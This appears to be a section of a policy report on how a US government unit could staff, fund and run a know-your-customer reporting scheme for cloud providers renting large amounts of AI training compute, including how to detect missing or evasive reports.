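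The assumption of 500 reports looks high for a scheme with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At 2023 prices, a training run of that size costs about $350 million, so 500 of them would cost $175 billion a year. Runs a tenth that size would cost $17.5 billion in total. The unit would reach 500 reports only if it also counted refused orders and updates to earlier reports. With 50 reports and ten investigations a year, the formula gives about 27 people, 20 of them in the core. A very high threshold saves less than one might expect because the government still has to pay for the expertise.

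Annual averages can also understate how many staff the unit needs. Five hundred reports a year is about ten a week, which 3.75 people can just about handle. If 30 arrived in one week, perhaps because a new chip had gone on sale, the same people would need three weeks to read them. The unit would have only days to decide whether to pause an order, so it would need either spare staff or colleagues trained to help.

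Federal agencies have to estimate how long their paperwork takes, but those estimates are of little use for deciding how many hours officials need for review. BIS has long estimated that its licence application form takes about half an hour to complete. That includes only the applicant's time filling in the form, not the applicant's earlier research or the official's work on the decision. Commerce's figure of $39 for a customer check in the 2024 proposal was likewise an estimate of the provider's cost, not the government's.

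The number of filings is a poor guide to staffing, as the November 2026 rule shows. Suppose 50 companies file its monthly shipment reports and each report takes an hour to check. Checking them would take 600 hours a year, less than half of one person's time. If 100 existing data centres also applied for licences under the rule's 90-day deadline, and each application took 80 hours, BIS would need five people to process them over a year, or 20 to decide them all in three months.

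### What FinCEN and BIS cost per post

At $250,000, the two schemes look cheap compared with real agencies. That sum would cover a salary of about $150,000, benefits and a modest share of office costs, but would leave little for building a database or flying investigators abroad.

Egan and Heim cite a 2024 budget of $229 million and 350 staff for FinCEN, or about $654,000 per post. These figures come from the president's budget request. Congress instead kept FinCEN at its 2023 level of about $190 million in both 2024 and 2025. The cost per post is high partly because FinCEN runs the systems that store and search reports from the whole financial industry.

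FinCEN receives far too many reports for its staff to spend an hour on each. Banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Reading them at that pace would take about 2,900 people, more than eight times the staff in the 2024 request. If 150 employees did nothing else, they would have about three minutes per report. FinCEN therefore has to leave most of the reading to software and to the police and other agencies that search the database. The broad scheme allows one hour per report, and the unit could keep that up only as long as the number of reports stayed in the tens of thousands.

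BIS is the closer comparison because it already regulates chips. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and its funded posts rose from 403 to 585. The broad scheme would need 254 people, more than the 182 posts BIS added in those 11 years, which is a reason to doubt that BIS could staff it quickly even with the money. The GAO recommended that Commerce plan its workforce over the long term, and Commerce agreed.

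BIS asked for $450 million for 2027, up from the $235 million enacted for 2026. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a trade law firm, the request includes 290 more enforcement agents, 57 posts for generating leads and prosecuting cases, and 38 engineers who would also serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases. BIS also wants 40 more officers abroad and 40 people for investigations that can lead to tariffs.

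Law firms disagree about what the request's figure of 1,077 posts means. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement* (2026) treats it as the number of posts BIS wants to add. Torres (2026) treats it as the total number the request would fund, and BIS's own figures support the second reading. Kessler's July testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), gave an increase of 370 enforcement posts, from 299 to 669. The engineers and the tariff staff bring the increase to 448. If 1,077 is the total, BIS has about 629 posts now, which is plausible since it had 585 in 2024. If 1,077 were the increase, more than half of the new posts would have no stated purpose.

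The cost of those posts varies with the work. Kessler's 38 engineers would cost $11.7 million, or about $308,000 each. According to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, the 290 agents and 23 support staff would cost nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 each. Agents need vehicles, equipment and training, and many get extra pay for irregular hours. Torres puts the enforcement share of the request at about $255 million, which works out to $381,000 per enforcement post, while Kessler puts it at $301 million, or $450,000 per post.

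| Basis for the cost of one post | Cost per post | Narrow scheme | Broad scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | $250,000 | $9.4 million | $63 million |
| BIS engineers, 2027 request | $308,000 | $11.5 million | $78 million |
| All of BIS, 2027 request | $418,000 | $16 million | $106 million |
| BIS agents and support staff, 2027 request | $485,000 | $18 million | $123 million |
| FinCEN, 2024 request | $654,000 | $25 million | $166 million |

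The BIS average seems the best single guide, since the unit would employ a mixture of engineers, investigators and office staff. At that average, the narrow scheme would cost about $16 million a year, or 7% of BIS's 2026 budget, and the broad scheme $106 million, or 45%. FinCEN's figure indicates how much a large reporting database can add to the cost. None of these figures includes the one-off cost of building the unit's own system.

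### Money from Congress

Most federal agencies depend on annual appropriations, the money Congress approves for each fiscal year. This would be the simplest way to fund the unit, and probably the only way in its first year, before it has rules that let it charge fees. But the unit would have to hire specialists for several years while Congress approved its funding one year at a time.

BIS's 2026 budget shows that a request can fall well short even with support from the president and part of Congress. The administration asked for $303 million while cutting many other agencies, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The House Appropriations Committee included the full amount in its bill, an increase of $112 million over 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). BIS received $235 million, or about 39%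 of the requested increase. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $158 million for the defence-related part of enforcement alone. Kessler puts the amount enforcement received at $122 million.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also supports the 2027 request. In April, its *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026) urged the leaders of both appropriations committees to fund the whole $215 million increase. Kessler was still arguing for it in July. If Congress granted the same share of the requested increase as it did the year before, BIS would get about $320 million instead of $450 million.

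Even the full $450 million would do little for a reporting scheme. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* describes the increase as almost entirely for enforcement rather than help with licensing. The 57 people who generate leads and prosecute cases would do the work closest to that of the unit's analysts. But Kessler requested no increase for BIS's Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which was responsible for the 2024 proposed cloud rule. That office is busy with a rule on Chinese and Russian technology in cars, and Kessler expects its workload to stay steady. If Commerce revived the cloud rule, it would have to take people from the car rule or ask for more money. The scheme should therefore have its own budget line, so that Congress can see what it is paying for and BIS cannot spend the money on agents.

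### Fees and fines

Several US regulators charge the companies they oversee. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by their fees and receives no annual appropriation. Companies that make or export weapons pay the State Department at least $3,000 a year to register, and the department can spend the money on its export-control work. But the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge for licence applications, so the reporting scheme's own statute would have to authorise a fee and let the unit keep it.

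A flat fee would suit the narrow scheme better than the broad one. To cover the narrow scheme's $16 million, each of 30 providers would pay about $530,000, which is little for a company that sells a single customer $350 million of compute. To cover the broad scheme's $106 million, each of 1,500 providers would pay about $71,000, which is trivial for Amazon but 3.5% of revenue for a hosting company that earns $2 million a year.

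A charge on compute would be fairer. The unit could charge one cent, or 0.2% of the 2023 price of $5 an hour, for each H100-hour rented to large customers. This could raise $16 million from about 1.6 billion chip-hours, roughly what 180,000 chips supply in a year. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, so the fee would require little new paperwork. The unit should not charge for each report, since that would give providers a reason to send fewer.

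Fees make the budget more predictable, but the unit would depend on a few payers. If three companies sold most of the compute, they would pay most of the costs and might expect some influence over how the unit spends the money. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the fee formula into law and continuing to approve the unit's total budget. The companies could then argue about the size of the budget in public hearings, but could not negotiate their own share with the regulator.

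Fines look like a more attractive source of funding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new BIS agents would bring in far more than they cost, and recent figures seem to support him. BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler. A later settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials was worth $252 million, more than BIS's 2026 budget.

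The same figures also show that fines are an unreliable source of income. At $485,000 per post, the 2024 penalties would have paid for 33 of the 313 agents and support staff in the request. More agents will probably find more violations, but much of the recent money came from a few very large cases, and the government can't count on one every year. A fine for failing to report a customer would usually be much smaller than one for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment. Penalties also normally go to the Treasury, so they can help justify the unit's budget but not fund it.

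It is better not to fund the regulator from fines. A regulator that depends on fines has a reason to look for easy violations by rich companies, and it loses income when companies comply. Providers would also be less willing to admit mistakes to an office that needed the money. The most practical mix is an appropriation for the first two or three years, then a fee on chip-hours for supervision and review. Congress could keep paying for investigations, since their cost is hard to predict and providers should not fund a case against one of their own customers.

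### Whether the checks are worth their cost

The unit's budget would be only part of the scheme's cost, because providers would also have to pay for the checks. In banking, the industry's share is far larger than the government's. Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, or about $178 for every dollar in FinCEN's 2024 budget request. LexisNexis sells compliance software and based its estimate on a survey, so the exact figure may be unreliable, but even a quarter of it would be many times FinCEN's request.

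Critics argue that this money achieves little. Ronald Pol (2020) calculated in *Anti-money laundering* that the worldwide system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover from criminals. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2016 that European authorities permanently confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. Given such results after decades of customer checks by banks, it is reasonable to ask why cloud companies should adopt the same checks.

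These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Nobody knows how much money criminals make, so any percentage of it is uncertain. Recovered money is also a poor measure of success, because bank records help to convict people whose money can no longer be recovered, and the checks deter some criminals from using banks. But deterrence is hard to measure, so supporters cannot show that the system is worth $40.7 billion either.

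The cost part of the objection depends mainly on how many customers a company has to check. Banks have hundreds of millions of accounts. Under the narrow scheme, even if a provider spent $100,000 on each of 500 customers, including a private intelligence report on the owners, the total would be $50 million a year. If 1,500 providers with 10,000 customers each had to check everyone, the total cost would be $585 million at Commerce's estimate of $39 per customer. It would be $7.5 billion at $500 per customer, the low end of the bank survey that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited.

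The burden would be heavier for small companies relative to their size. In a 2020 study of 11 banks, the GAO found that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act cost the three smallest about 2% of their operating expenses and the three largest less than 1%. A narrow scheme avoids most of the burden on small hosts because they rarely have a customer near the threshold.

A rough calculation shows how much damage the scheme would have to prevent to pay for itself. Suppose each of the 30 providers in the narrow scheme spends $2 million a year on compliance. With the unit's $16 million, the total is $76 million a year. If a hidden training run would cause $10 billion in damage, the scheme would break even by preventing one such run about every 130 years. If the 1,500 providers in the broad scheme spend an average of $500,000 each, the total is $856 million a year, and the scheme would have to prevent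 one such run about every 12 years. Both the $10 billion figure and the ability of the checks to stop such a run are assumptions.

A high threshold answers the second assumption in that objection least well. With fewer customers to check, staff have more time to examine each one, but a well-funded government could still use a respectable front company, as money launderers do, or split the work among several providers. No country has run a compute scheme for long enough to show how often the checks would catch this. The unit should therefore publish what it spends and how many violations it finds, and Congress should make the scheme expire after a set period, perhaps five years, unless it votes to continue it.

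The low cost also depends on the threshold staying high. If better algorithms forced the government to lower it, the unit might have twice as many providers to supervise and three times as many reports and investigations. With the same hours for each task and the same core, the narrow scheme would grow from 38 people to 69. At BIS's average cost per post, its budget would rise from $16 million to about $29 million. The director should give Congress that estimate along with any proposal to lower the threshold, since recruiting 31 more people could take longer than changing the rule.

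## Receiving, protecting and using the reports

The staffing estimate for the narrow scheme allows 12 hours to review each report. Whether that is enough depends on what providers send and how the unit handles it. The earlier example of a Singapore-registered customer that orders 20,000 H100s for 90 days is a useful case to follow.

### From filing to decision

The cloud company in Virginia first fills in a standard form. The version below builds on Egan and Heim's draft list of checks and adds details the unit's engineers and ownership analysts would need.

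| Part of the form | Fields |
|---|---|
| Filing | Provider, compliance contact, date, number of any earlier report on the same customer |
| Customer | Legal name and form, country and number of registration, registered address, tax number, directors, board members and senior managers |
| Owners | For each beneficial owner: name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address, identity number, size of stake and the companies through which they hold it |
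| Order | Type and number of chips, data centre, start and end dates, operations so far and expected total |
| Purpose | Customer's description of the work, and anyone to whom it will sublet |
| Payment | Name, bank and country of the paying account; source of the money |
| Reason for the report | The high-risk criterion that the customer meets, with evidence |
| Checks and action | Registries consulted, facts the provider could not verify, and whether it has started, held or refused the order |

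Most fields on the reporting form take a number, a date or a choice from a list, because software can compare those reliably across reports. One short text box lets the provider add anything the other fields don't cover.

The provider files through an encrypted website open only to compliance staff it has named in advance. It gets a receipt with a case number, which it can use to prove that it reported on time.

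The unit's software then looks for the same customer and owners in earlier reports. Names alone are unreliable, since many people share a name and a Chinese name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Company numbers, dates of birth and identity numbers are more reliable, and an analyst should settle doubtful matches.

The software also checks everyone on the form against sanctions and export lists. Checking names alone can miss many companies, because an unlisted company may be owned by a listed one. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending its restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS's lists named just over 3,000 entities, and Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025) estimated that the rule raised the total well into the tens of thousands. BIS suspended the rule that November.

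Next, the software gives the case a score that sets its place in the queue. Suppose it adds 30 points if the provider could not verify an owner, 25 if the order is too large for the stated purpose, 20 for unclear funding and 15 for a company less than a year old. If the Singapore customer has an unverified owner and says it needs 20,000 chips for a weather model, it scores 55. The unit might send anything above 50 to an analyst the same day, and send a confirmed match with a sanctions list straight to the official who can pause an order. These weights are guesses, and with 500 reports a year, few of them about real violations, the unit would need years of data to improve them statistically. Analysts should therefore read the low-scoring reports too.

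The analyst works out who controls the customer, asks the provider about any gaps and consults the unit's engineers about the order. The analyst can then close the case, refer it to BIS or the Justice Department, or recommend a pause. If the unverified owner is a Chinese investor who is not on any list, and the customer can credibly explain the size of its order, the analyst would probably close the case and ask the provider to report any change of ownership.

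| Step | Illustrative target |
|---|---|
| Provider files the report | One working day after it notices the high-risk criterion |
| Website checks that the form is complete and issues a receipt | 5 minutes |
| Software matches identities, checks lists and assigns a score | 1 hour |
| Analyst starts the review | Same day for high scores, within two working days for the rest |
| Provider answers questions | Two working days |
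| Unit closes the case, refers it or pauses the order | Five working days after filing |
| Unit gives the provider feedback | 30 days after the decision |

Banks normally have 30 days to file a report after they notice something suspicious. If compute providers had the same deadline, a customer could be halfway through a 60-day training run before the unit received a report.

### How FinCEN handles suspicious activity reports

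FinCEN receives too many reports to follow each one in this way. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) explains that a bank must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if, among other things, it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime. FinCEN stores the reports and publishes analyses of trends. Most law-enforcement agencies search the database through FinCEN's website, but some of the biggest users, including the FBI and the Internal Revenue Service, receive copies to search on their own systems.

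Nobody knows what share of the reports anyone reads, and GAO found that agencies largely do not record how they use them. A 2021 law required the Justice Department to produce annual statistics, including how often the reports contributed to arrests and convictions, but none of the agencies the department asked supplied them.

The nearest official figure is for cash transaction reports, which banks must file on every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not. GAO found that law enforcement opened about 5.4% of these reports in FinCEN's system between 2014 and 2023, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The share may well be higher for suspicious activity reports, since banks file those only when something looks wrong. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, the median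 bank that kept track heard back from law enforcement on about 4% of its suspicious activity reports. That probably understates their use, because an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank.

GAO (2020) surveyed six federal law-enforcement agencies and estimated that about 72% of relevant staff had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. A database of these reports can be valuable to investigators even if most of them go unused, because an investigator who searches for a suspect's name may need only one report out of thousands. But that approach suits crimes that investigators examine months or years later. A compute regulator that waited for someone to search its files would usually be too late to stop a training run, so it needs few enough reports for its staff to read them all.

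### Why vague duties produce too many reports

A bank must report a crime it has "reason to suspect", so it has to guess what an examiner will later think it should have noticed. Compute providers would face the same problem under a vague rule. Suppose a report costs a provider $500 to prepare, and failing to file a required one costs it $1 million. Filing is then cheaper whenever the chance that the report is required exceeds one in 2,000, so the provider will report even customers it considers almost certainly harmless.

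In 2011 the economist Előd Takáts modelled a problem he called "crying wolf", in which excessive fines for missed reports lead banks to report so many transactions that the government can no longer tell which ones matter. American experience fits the model. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009), banks filed about 163,000 suspicious activity reports in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007. Officials and banks attributed the rise mainly to automated monitoring and to well-publicised penalties against a few banks.

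Some of the risk factors that Egan and Heim offer for consultation are also vague. A cautious provider could read "significant ties to a country of concern" as covering any company with a Chinese-born director. Their list would work better with precise tests, such as those in the right-hand column below, where the numbers are only illustrative.

| Draft risk factor | More precise test |
|---|---|
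| Significant ties to a country of concern | A company or public body based there owns at least 10% of the customer or can appoint a director |
| Source of funding not clear | The customer cannot document the source of at least 80% of the contract price within ten days |
| Far more compute than leading models typically need | The order is more than twice the largest training run in the unit's latest quarterly notice |
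| Large amounts of data going to or from a country of concern | More than one terabyte a week, enough to hold a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each |

Precise tests are easier to evade, since an investor can avoid a 10% threshold by stopping at 9.9%. The form should therefore have an optional category for anything else that worries the provider. The law should protect providers that use this category in good faith and not penalise those that leave it blank.

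The tests that trigger a report also need regular updates. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1972. If it had kept pace with inflation, it would have been $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer cash reports each year since 2014.

Feedback helps providers learn which reports are worth filing. The unit can't reveal an investigation, but it can tell a provider that a report was useful, duplicated another or left out an owner. If 45 of the 50 reports under one test turn out to be of no use, the unit can narrow the test or drop it. To avoid the Justice Department's problem with missing statistics, the unit should use software that requires analysts to record the outcome before closing a case, and agencies that accept a referral should have to report back within, say, 90 days.

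FinCEN is trying to reduce low-value work in banking. Its April 2026 proposal would have banks direct more attention and resources to riskier customers, and FinCEN accepts that banks cannot detect and report every suspicious transaction (The National Law Review, *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*). But the proposal would not change the reporting requirements themselves or make law enforcement more open about how it uses the reports (Mondaq, *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program*, 2026).

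### One project, three providers

Good forms and precise tests do not help if a customer arranges its work so that nobody has to file a report. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a developer wants to use 1.2 × 10²⁶ without identifying its owners. It rents 13,000 H100s for 90 days from each of three providers. At 40% of top speed, each provider supplies:

13,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ operations

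| Provider | Work | Operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Initial training | 4 × 10²⁵ | 40% |
| B | Reinforcement learning | 4 × 10²⁵ | 40% |
| C | Generating training data | 4 × 10²⁵ | 40% |
| Total | | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 120% |

None of the providers would even reach the 50% warning level that Egan and Heim suggest. The developer also doesn't have to link the three data centres into one machine, because it can copy the data and the partly trained model from one to the next.

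A provider cannot detect this from its own records. The unit cannot detect it either if providers report only high-risk customers above the threshold. Someone has to add the three amounts together, which requires either a regulator that receives reports from all the providers or a system the providers share.

The simplest solution is a short usage statement for every customer above a lower limit. The statement would give the customer's identity and its total operations over the past 12 months, but not what they were for. If the lower limit is a fraction *f* of the threshold, a customer would need more than 1/*f* providers to reach the threshold without appearing in any statement. That means at least five providers with a limit of 25%, and at least 11 with a limit of 10%. Each of the 11 would have to rent the customer nearly 3,000 H100s for 90 days, which few companies could arrange quietly.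 The 10% limit would still leave out almost all cloud customers, since reaching it takes 10²⁵ operations, which cost about $35 million at 2023 prices.

The developer could also sign each contract through a different shell company, so the usage statement needs to list the customer's owners and bank account. The drawback is that providers would have to identify the owners of more customers, even though most of those customers would never reach the full threshold.

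A combined total above the threshold is a reason to check a customer's identity, but it isn't evidence of wrongdoing. Many honest developers rent from several providers because no single one has enough chips available.

### Comparing customer lists without revealing them

Egan and Heim suggest that providers could look for shared customers themselves. They mention private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. One common version works as follows:

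1. Both providers use the same public method to turn each customer's registration number into a new number, *h*.
2. Provider A raises every *h* to a secret power *a*, and provider B raises every *h* to a secret power *b*. Each keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number, which makes the step practically impossible to reverse.
3. They exchange the results, and each applies its own secret power to the other's numbers.
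4. A customer on both lists now has the same number on both, because (*h*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ.

In a small example with the prime 23, *h* = 5, *a* = 6 and *b* = 15, provider A gets a remainder of 8 and provider B gets 19. Each then raises the other's number to its own power and gets a remainder of 2, so they know they share this customer.

The basic method finds shared customers but does not add up their usage, although more advanced versions can. It also needs an exact match, so it would miss a customer that rents through three shell companies with different registration numbers. A provider could also abuse the method by adding every well-known AI developer to its own list and seeing which of them rent from a competitor.

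That last risk is why antitrust law is a concern, since competitors that know each other's customers can agree not to pursue them or avoid undercutting each other's prices. Egan and Heim therefore ask the Commerce Department to publish guidance with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law. As a precedent, they cite an earlier statement by the two antitrust agencies that a well-designed scheme for sharing information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The comparison is limited, because the name of a customer who spends $140 million with a competitor has far more commercial value than a hacker's internet address.

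The guidance could let compliance staff exchange coded identities and rough usage levels but forbid them to share prices, discounts or contract end dates. Congress could also write an exemption into the scheme's statute, as it did in 2015 for information on cyber threats.

Sending usage statements only to the unit would avoid most of this problem, because the providers would learn nothing about each other. The unit could ask each provider to check a customer's owners without saying who else rents to that customer. Private set intersection would be more useful for comparing records with a foreign regulator, or for checking a provider's customers against a classified list that the unit cannot share.

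### The ownership register that the 2023 proposal relied on

To match shell companies, the unit has to know who owns them. From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies in the United States to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. Writing shortly before FinCEN opened its register of these owners, Egan and Heim thought it could make shell companies less useful for evasion, though they expected determined actors to keep trying.

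In March 2025, FinCEN exempted almost all of these companies. It estimated that about 20,000 would still have to report, down from more than 32 million, according to Mayer Brown's *End Of The Road* (2025). In August 2026, FinCEN made the change permanent and said it would delete the information it already held on US persons.

The register now covers only the non-American owners of foreign companies registered to do business in a US state. The Singapore customer could easily stay out of it. If it rents chips over the internet and has no other business in the United States, it may not need to register in any state. If it sets up a Delaware company to sign the contract, that company is exempt. Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026) also identifies this gap.

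The courts may still restore the register. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026, arguing that Congress did not let FinCEN exempt more than 99.9% of the companies the Act covered. The National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* reports that FinCEN plans to finish deleting the old records by February 2027. Two local prosecutors have filed a separate suit to save roughly 15 million records, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. The Treasury told CBS that it had weighed the cost to small businesses and the benefit to national security.

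Even a restored register would not be enough, because the Act gives access to government agencies and, with a customer's consent, to banks, but not to cloud companies. The provider therefore has to get the information from the customer. It should ask for a signed chart tracing the customer's ownership to individual people, for the share records of each company in between, and for notice of any change within 30 days. It can check parts of the chart against foreign registers, such as Britain's public one.

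The customer's bank is another source, since US banks still have to identify the owners of most business customers. But the bank's information may be old. In November 2026, FinCEN proposed that banks no longer be required to repeat the check each time an existing business customer opens another account (Gayed, 2026, *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File*). A provider that asks a bank for confirmation should also ask when the bank last checked.

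The unit should keep the results in its own register of customers above the lower limit. The register might cover a few hundred companies, each spending tens of millions of dollars on compute, so the Treasury's concern about small businesses would hardly apply.

### What the FinCEN Files suggest about secrecy

The unit's files would show who is training large models, on how many chips and in which buildings. A foreign intelligence service could use them to choose which data centre to break into, and a competitor could estimate when a rival's next model would be ready. Government systems are not always safe. In December 2024 the US Treasury disclosed that hackers backed by the Chinese state had got into its computers through a software contractor.

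Staff can also leak reports. BuzzFeed News' *Suspicious Activity Reports Were At The Heart Of The FinCEN Files* describes an investigation by BuzzFeed and more than 100 other news organisations, published in September 2020. Using more than 2,100 suspicious activity reports on transactions from 1999 to 2017, the journalists showed that large banks had continued to move money for customers they had reported. In a related case, a FinCEN adviser, Natalie Edwards, admitted giving reports to a BuzzFeed reporter. Prosecutors said she had saved reports to a flash drive and sent photographs of them from her phone. She had earlier raised concerns through official channels. A court sentenced her to six months in prison in 2021.

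The unit can make such a leak harder by letting analysts open only the cases assigned to them. Staff who look for structuring need to search all the files, but they can do most of that work with codes in place of names and get a colleague's approval each time they need a name. The system should block downloads to external drives, and staff should read the most sensitive files in rooms without phones.

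The unit should not give other agencies copies of its database, because it cannot control who reads them. FinCEN let more than 85% of federal law-enforcement agencies search its database directly, along with 54% of state agencies and 1% of local ones, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. GAO worried that agencies without access were missing useful evidence. This risk is smaller with compute reports, which local police will rarely need, so the unit can require other agencies to request files for a named case.

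An audit log should record every search, view and printout. The unit's managers should not be the only people who read it, since they may be misusing the files themselves. Commerce's inspector general could review the log each month and get an automatic alert when someone opens far more files than usual.

Deleting old data reduces what a thief can take. The unit could delete usage statements and closed reports after two years and keep referred cases until the investigation or trial ends. Investigators would lose some old leads, but they could still ask the provider for its own records.

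Staff also need a safe way to report misconduct inside the unit, for example to the inspector general or a congressional committee. Edwards's case suggests that having such a channel is not enough unless someone answers the complaint, preferably by a fixed deadline.

### Civil-liberties objections

The broadest objection is that the government would collect information about people it doesn't suspect of anything. Heim and colleagues compare compute providers to airlines and telephone companies, which some governments already require to keep customer records. The telephone comparison also supports the objection, because the EU's highest court struck down the EU's data-retention law in 2014, partly for covering practically everyone. A scheme that covers a few hundred companies is much easier to defend, and it doesn't need to collect the customer's code, training data or conversations. But the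 government would still hold the home addresses of those companies' directors and owners.

Critics also fear that officials will use the data for other purposes, and a recent dispute over drivers' records gives them reason to. According to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026), a federal court temporarily stopped the Trump administration from obtaining the states' database of commercial drivers in September 2026. The plaintiffs allege that two federal departments were secretly building their own version without legal limits on its use. The scheme's statute should therefore forbid uses such as tax collection and immigration enforcement, and let people sue if an agency breaks the rule. People can sue only if they learn of the misuse, so the unit should publish how often each agency requests files and why.

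A profile based on links to China could also lead providers to treat Chinese-born researchers as suspects. Tests based on control and funding reduce this risk, but an anxious provider may still report a customer because of a director's surname. The unit should return such reports and include them in its published statistics.

Finally, customers cannot correct a report they don't know about. Telling them about every report would warn the few who are hiding something, so secrecy is reasonable until the unit goes beyond reading the file and pauses an order. Idling the Singapore customer's 20,000 chips would cost about $2.4 million a day at 2023 prices, and it might happen only because an owner shares a name with someone on a sanctions list. When an order is paused, the customer should immediately get the reasons, except for any classified details, and a decision on its appeal within days.

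## Checking providers and enforcing the rules

The hardest part of enforcement is finding out that a report is missing, because a provider that never asks who owns its customers, or asks but doesn't report the answer, sends the unit nothing to review.

Only when reports are common does the number a provider files give a useful clue to whether it is looking for reportable activity. Suppose 30 similar providers file 500 reports a year, or about 17 each. A provider that files none is almost certainly not looking. But if the 30 providers file only 50 reports a year, about one in five would file none by chance. A high reporting threshold makes reports rare, so the unit needs other ways to check.

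### Six ways to find a missing report

Desk review is the cheapest way to check a provider. An analyst compares the documents the provider has sent with each other and with public ones. US-listed companies have to disclose when a single customer brings in at least 10% of their revenue. The AI cloud company CoreWeave, for example, said that Microsoft accounted for 62% of its 2024 revenue. If a provider told investors about a customer that size but left it out of its usage statements, an analyst could notice the omission. Desk review will not find a customer that is missing from every document.

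On-site inspectors can see records that the provider did not choose to send. They should pick customer files from the billing ledger, which the provider needs to get paid, rather than from a list its compliance department drew up. If a provider has 40 large customers and failed to report two of them, an inspector who reads ten files at random has a 44% chance of finding at least one of the two. With 20 files, the chance is 76%. At two hours a file, reading all 40 would take only 80 hours, so inspectors in a narrow scheme have little reason to sample.

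A provider can alter its ledger more easily than it can hide its chips, so the unit should also compare reports with chip sales. Suppose sales records show that a provider bought 60,000 H100s, which could supply about 526 million chip-hours a year. If the provider's bills, its own use and idle time account for only 400 million, the unit should ask about the other 126 million, because a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours.

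The sales records have to include indirect sales. Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre operator that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. Nvidia had told the government that its inspections found the hardware where it should be. Bloomberg then analysed trade records and found that Nvidia's count had missed 50,000 chips that Megaspeed bought through Nvidia's hardware partners. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but would not say how many chips it found there.

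Electricity use is another check on the number of chips. With their servers, 20,000 H100s draw up to 25.5 megawatts before cooling, so a data centre that uses only ten megawatts cannot be running them all at full load. But electricity use does not reveal chips that are not plugged in. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that computers often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Inspectors therefore have to visit warehouses as well as data halls.

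The unit can also send in test customers, as in the pilot, because it knows in advance whether the provider should report them. An investigator sets up a company whose hidden owner fits the high-risk profile, asks a provider for 20,000 chips and checks whether the provider reports the request. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman used this method on firms that set up companies for clients. They posed as consultants and sent the firms more than 7,400 emails. In about 48% of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper proof of identity, although international standards required it.

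If a provider's staff would accept one false customer in five, ten tests would have an 89% chance of catching them at least once. But the unit cannot pay for 20,000 chips, so it has to withdraw before the contract starts. The test therefore covers only the checks on new customers and will not reveal a provider that protects a valuable, long-standing customer.

Outside auditors can look at procedures in more depth than a small unit has time for. US banks already have to arrange independent tests of their anti-money-laundering controls. Some auditors also know the cloud industry because, under the FedRAMP programme, accredited firms assess the security of cloud services that companies sell to federal agencies.

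An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the provider chooses and pays it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy at industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where each plant normally hired its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The unit could copy the whole arrangement, with providers paying into a fund and the unit assigning the auditors and rechecking some of their work.

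Employees may know things that aren't in any document, such as a manager's instruction not to ask about a customer's owners. Egan and Heim point to a US law of December 2022 that increased rewards for tips about money laundering. Whistleblowers can now receive 10% to 30% of the penalty if it exceeds $1 million. On a $20 million fine, that is $2 million to $6 million, which might be enough to persuade an engineer who could lose a career and a large grant of shares. But a whistleblower scheme can't replace inspections, because the unit doesn't control when a tip arrives or which provider it concerns.

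The narrow scheme allows 200 hours a year to supervise each of 30 providers, or 6,000 hours in total. The table shows one way to divide these hours.

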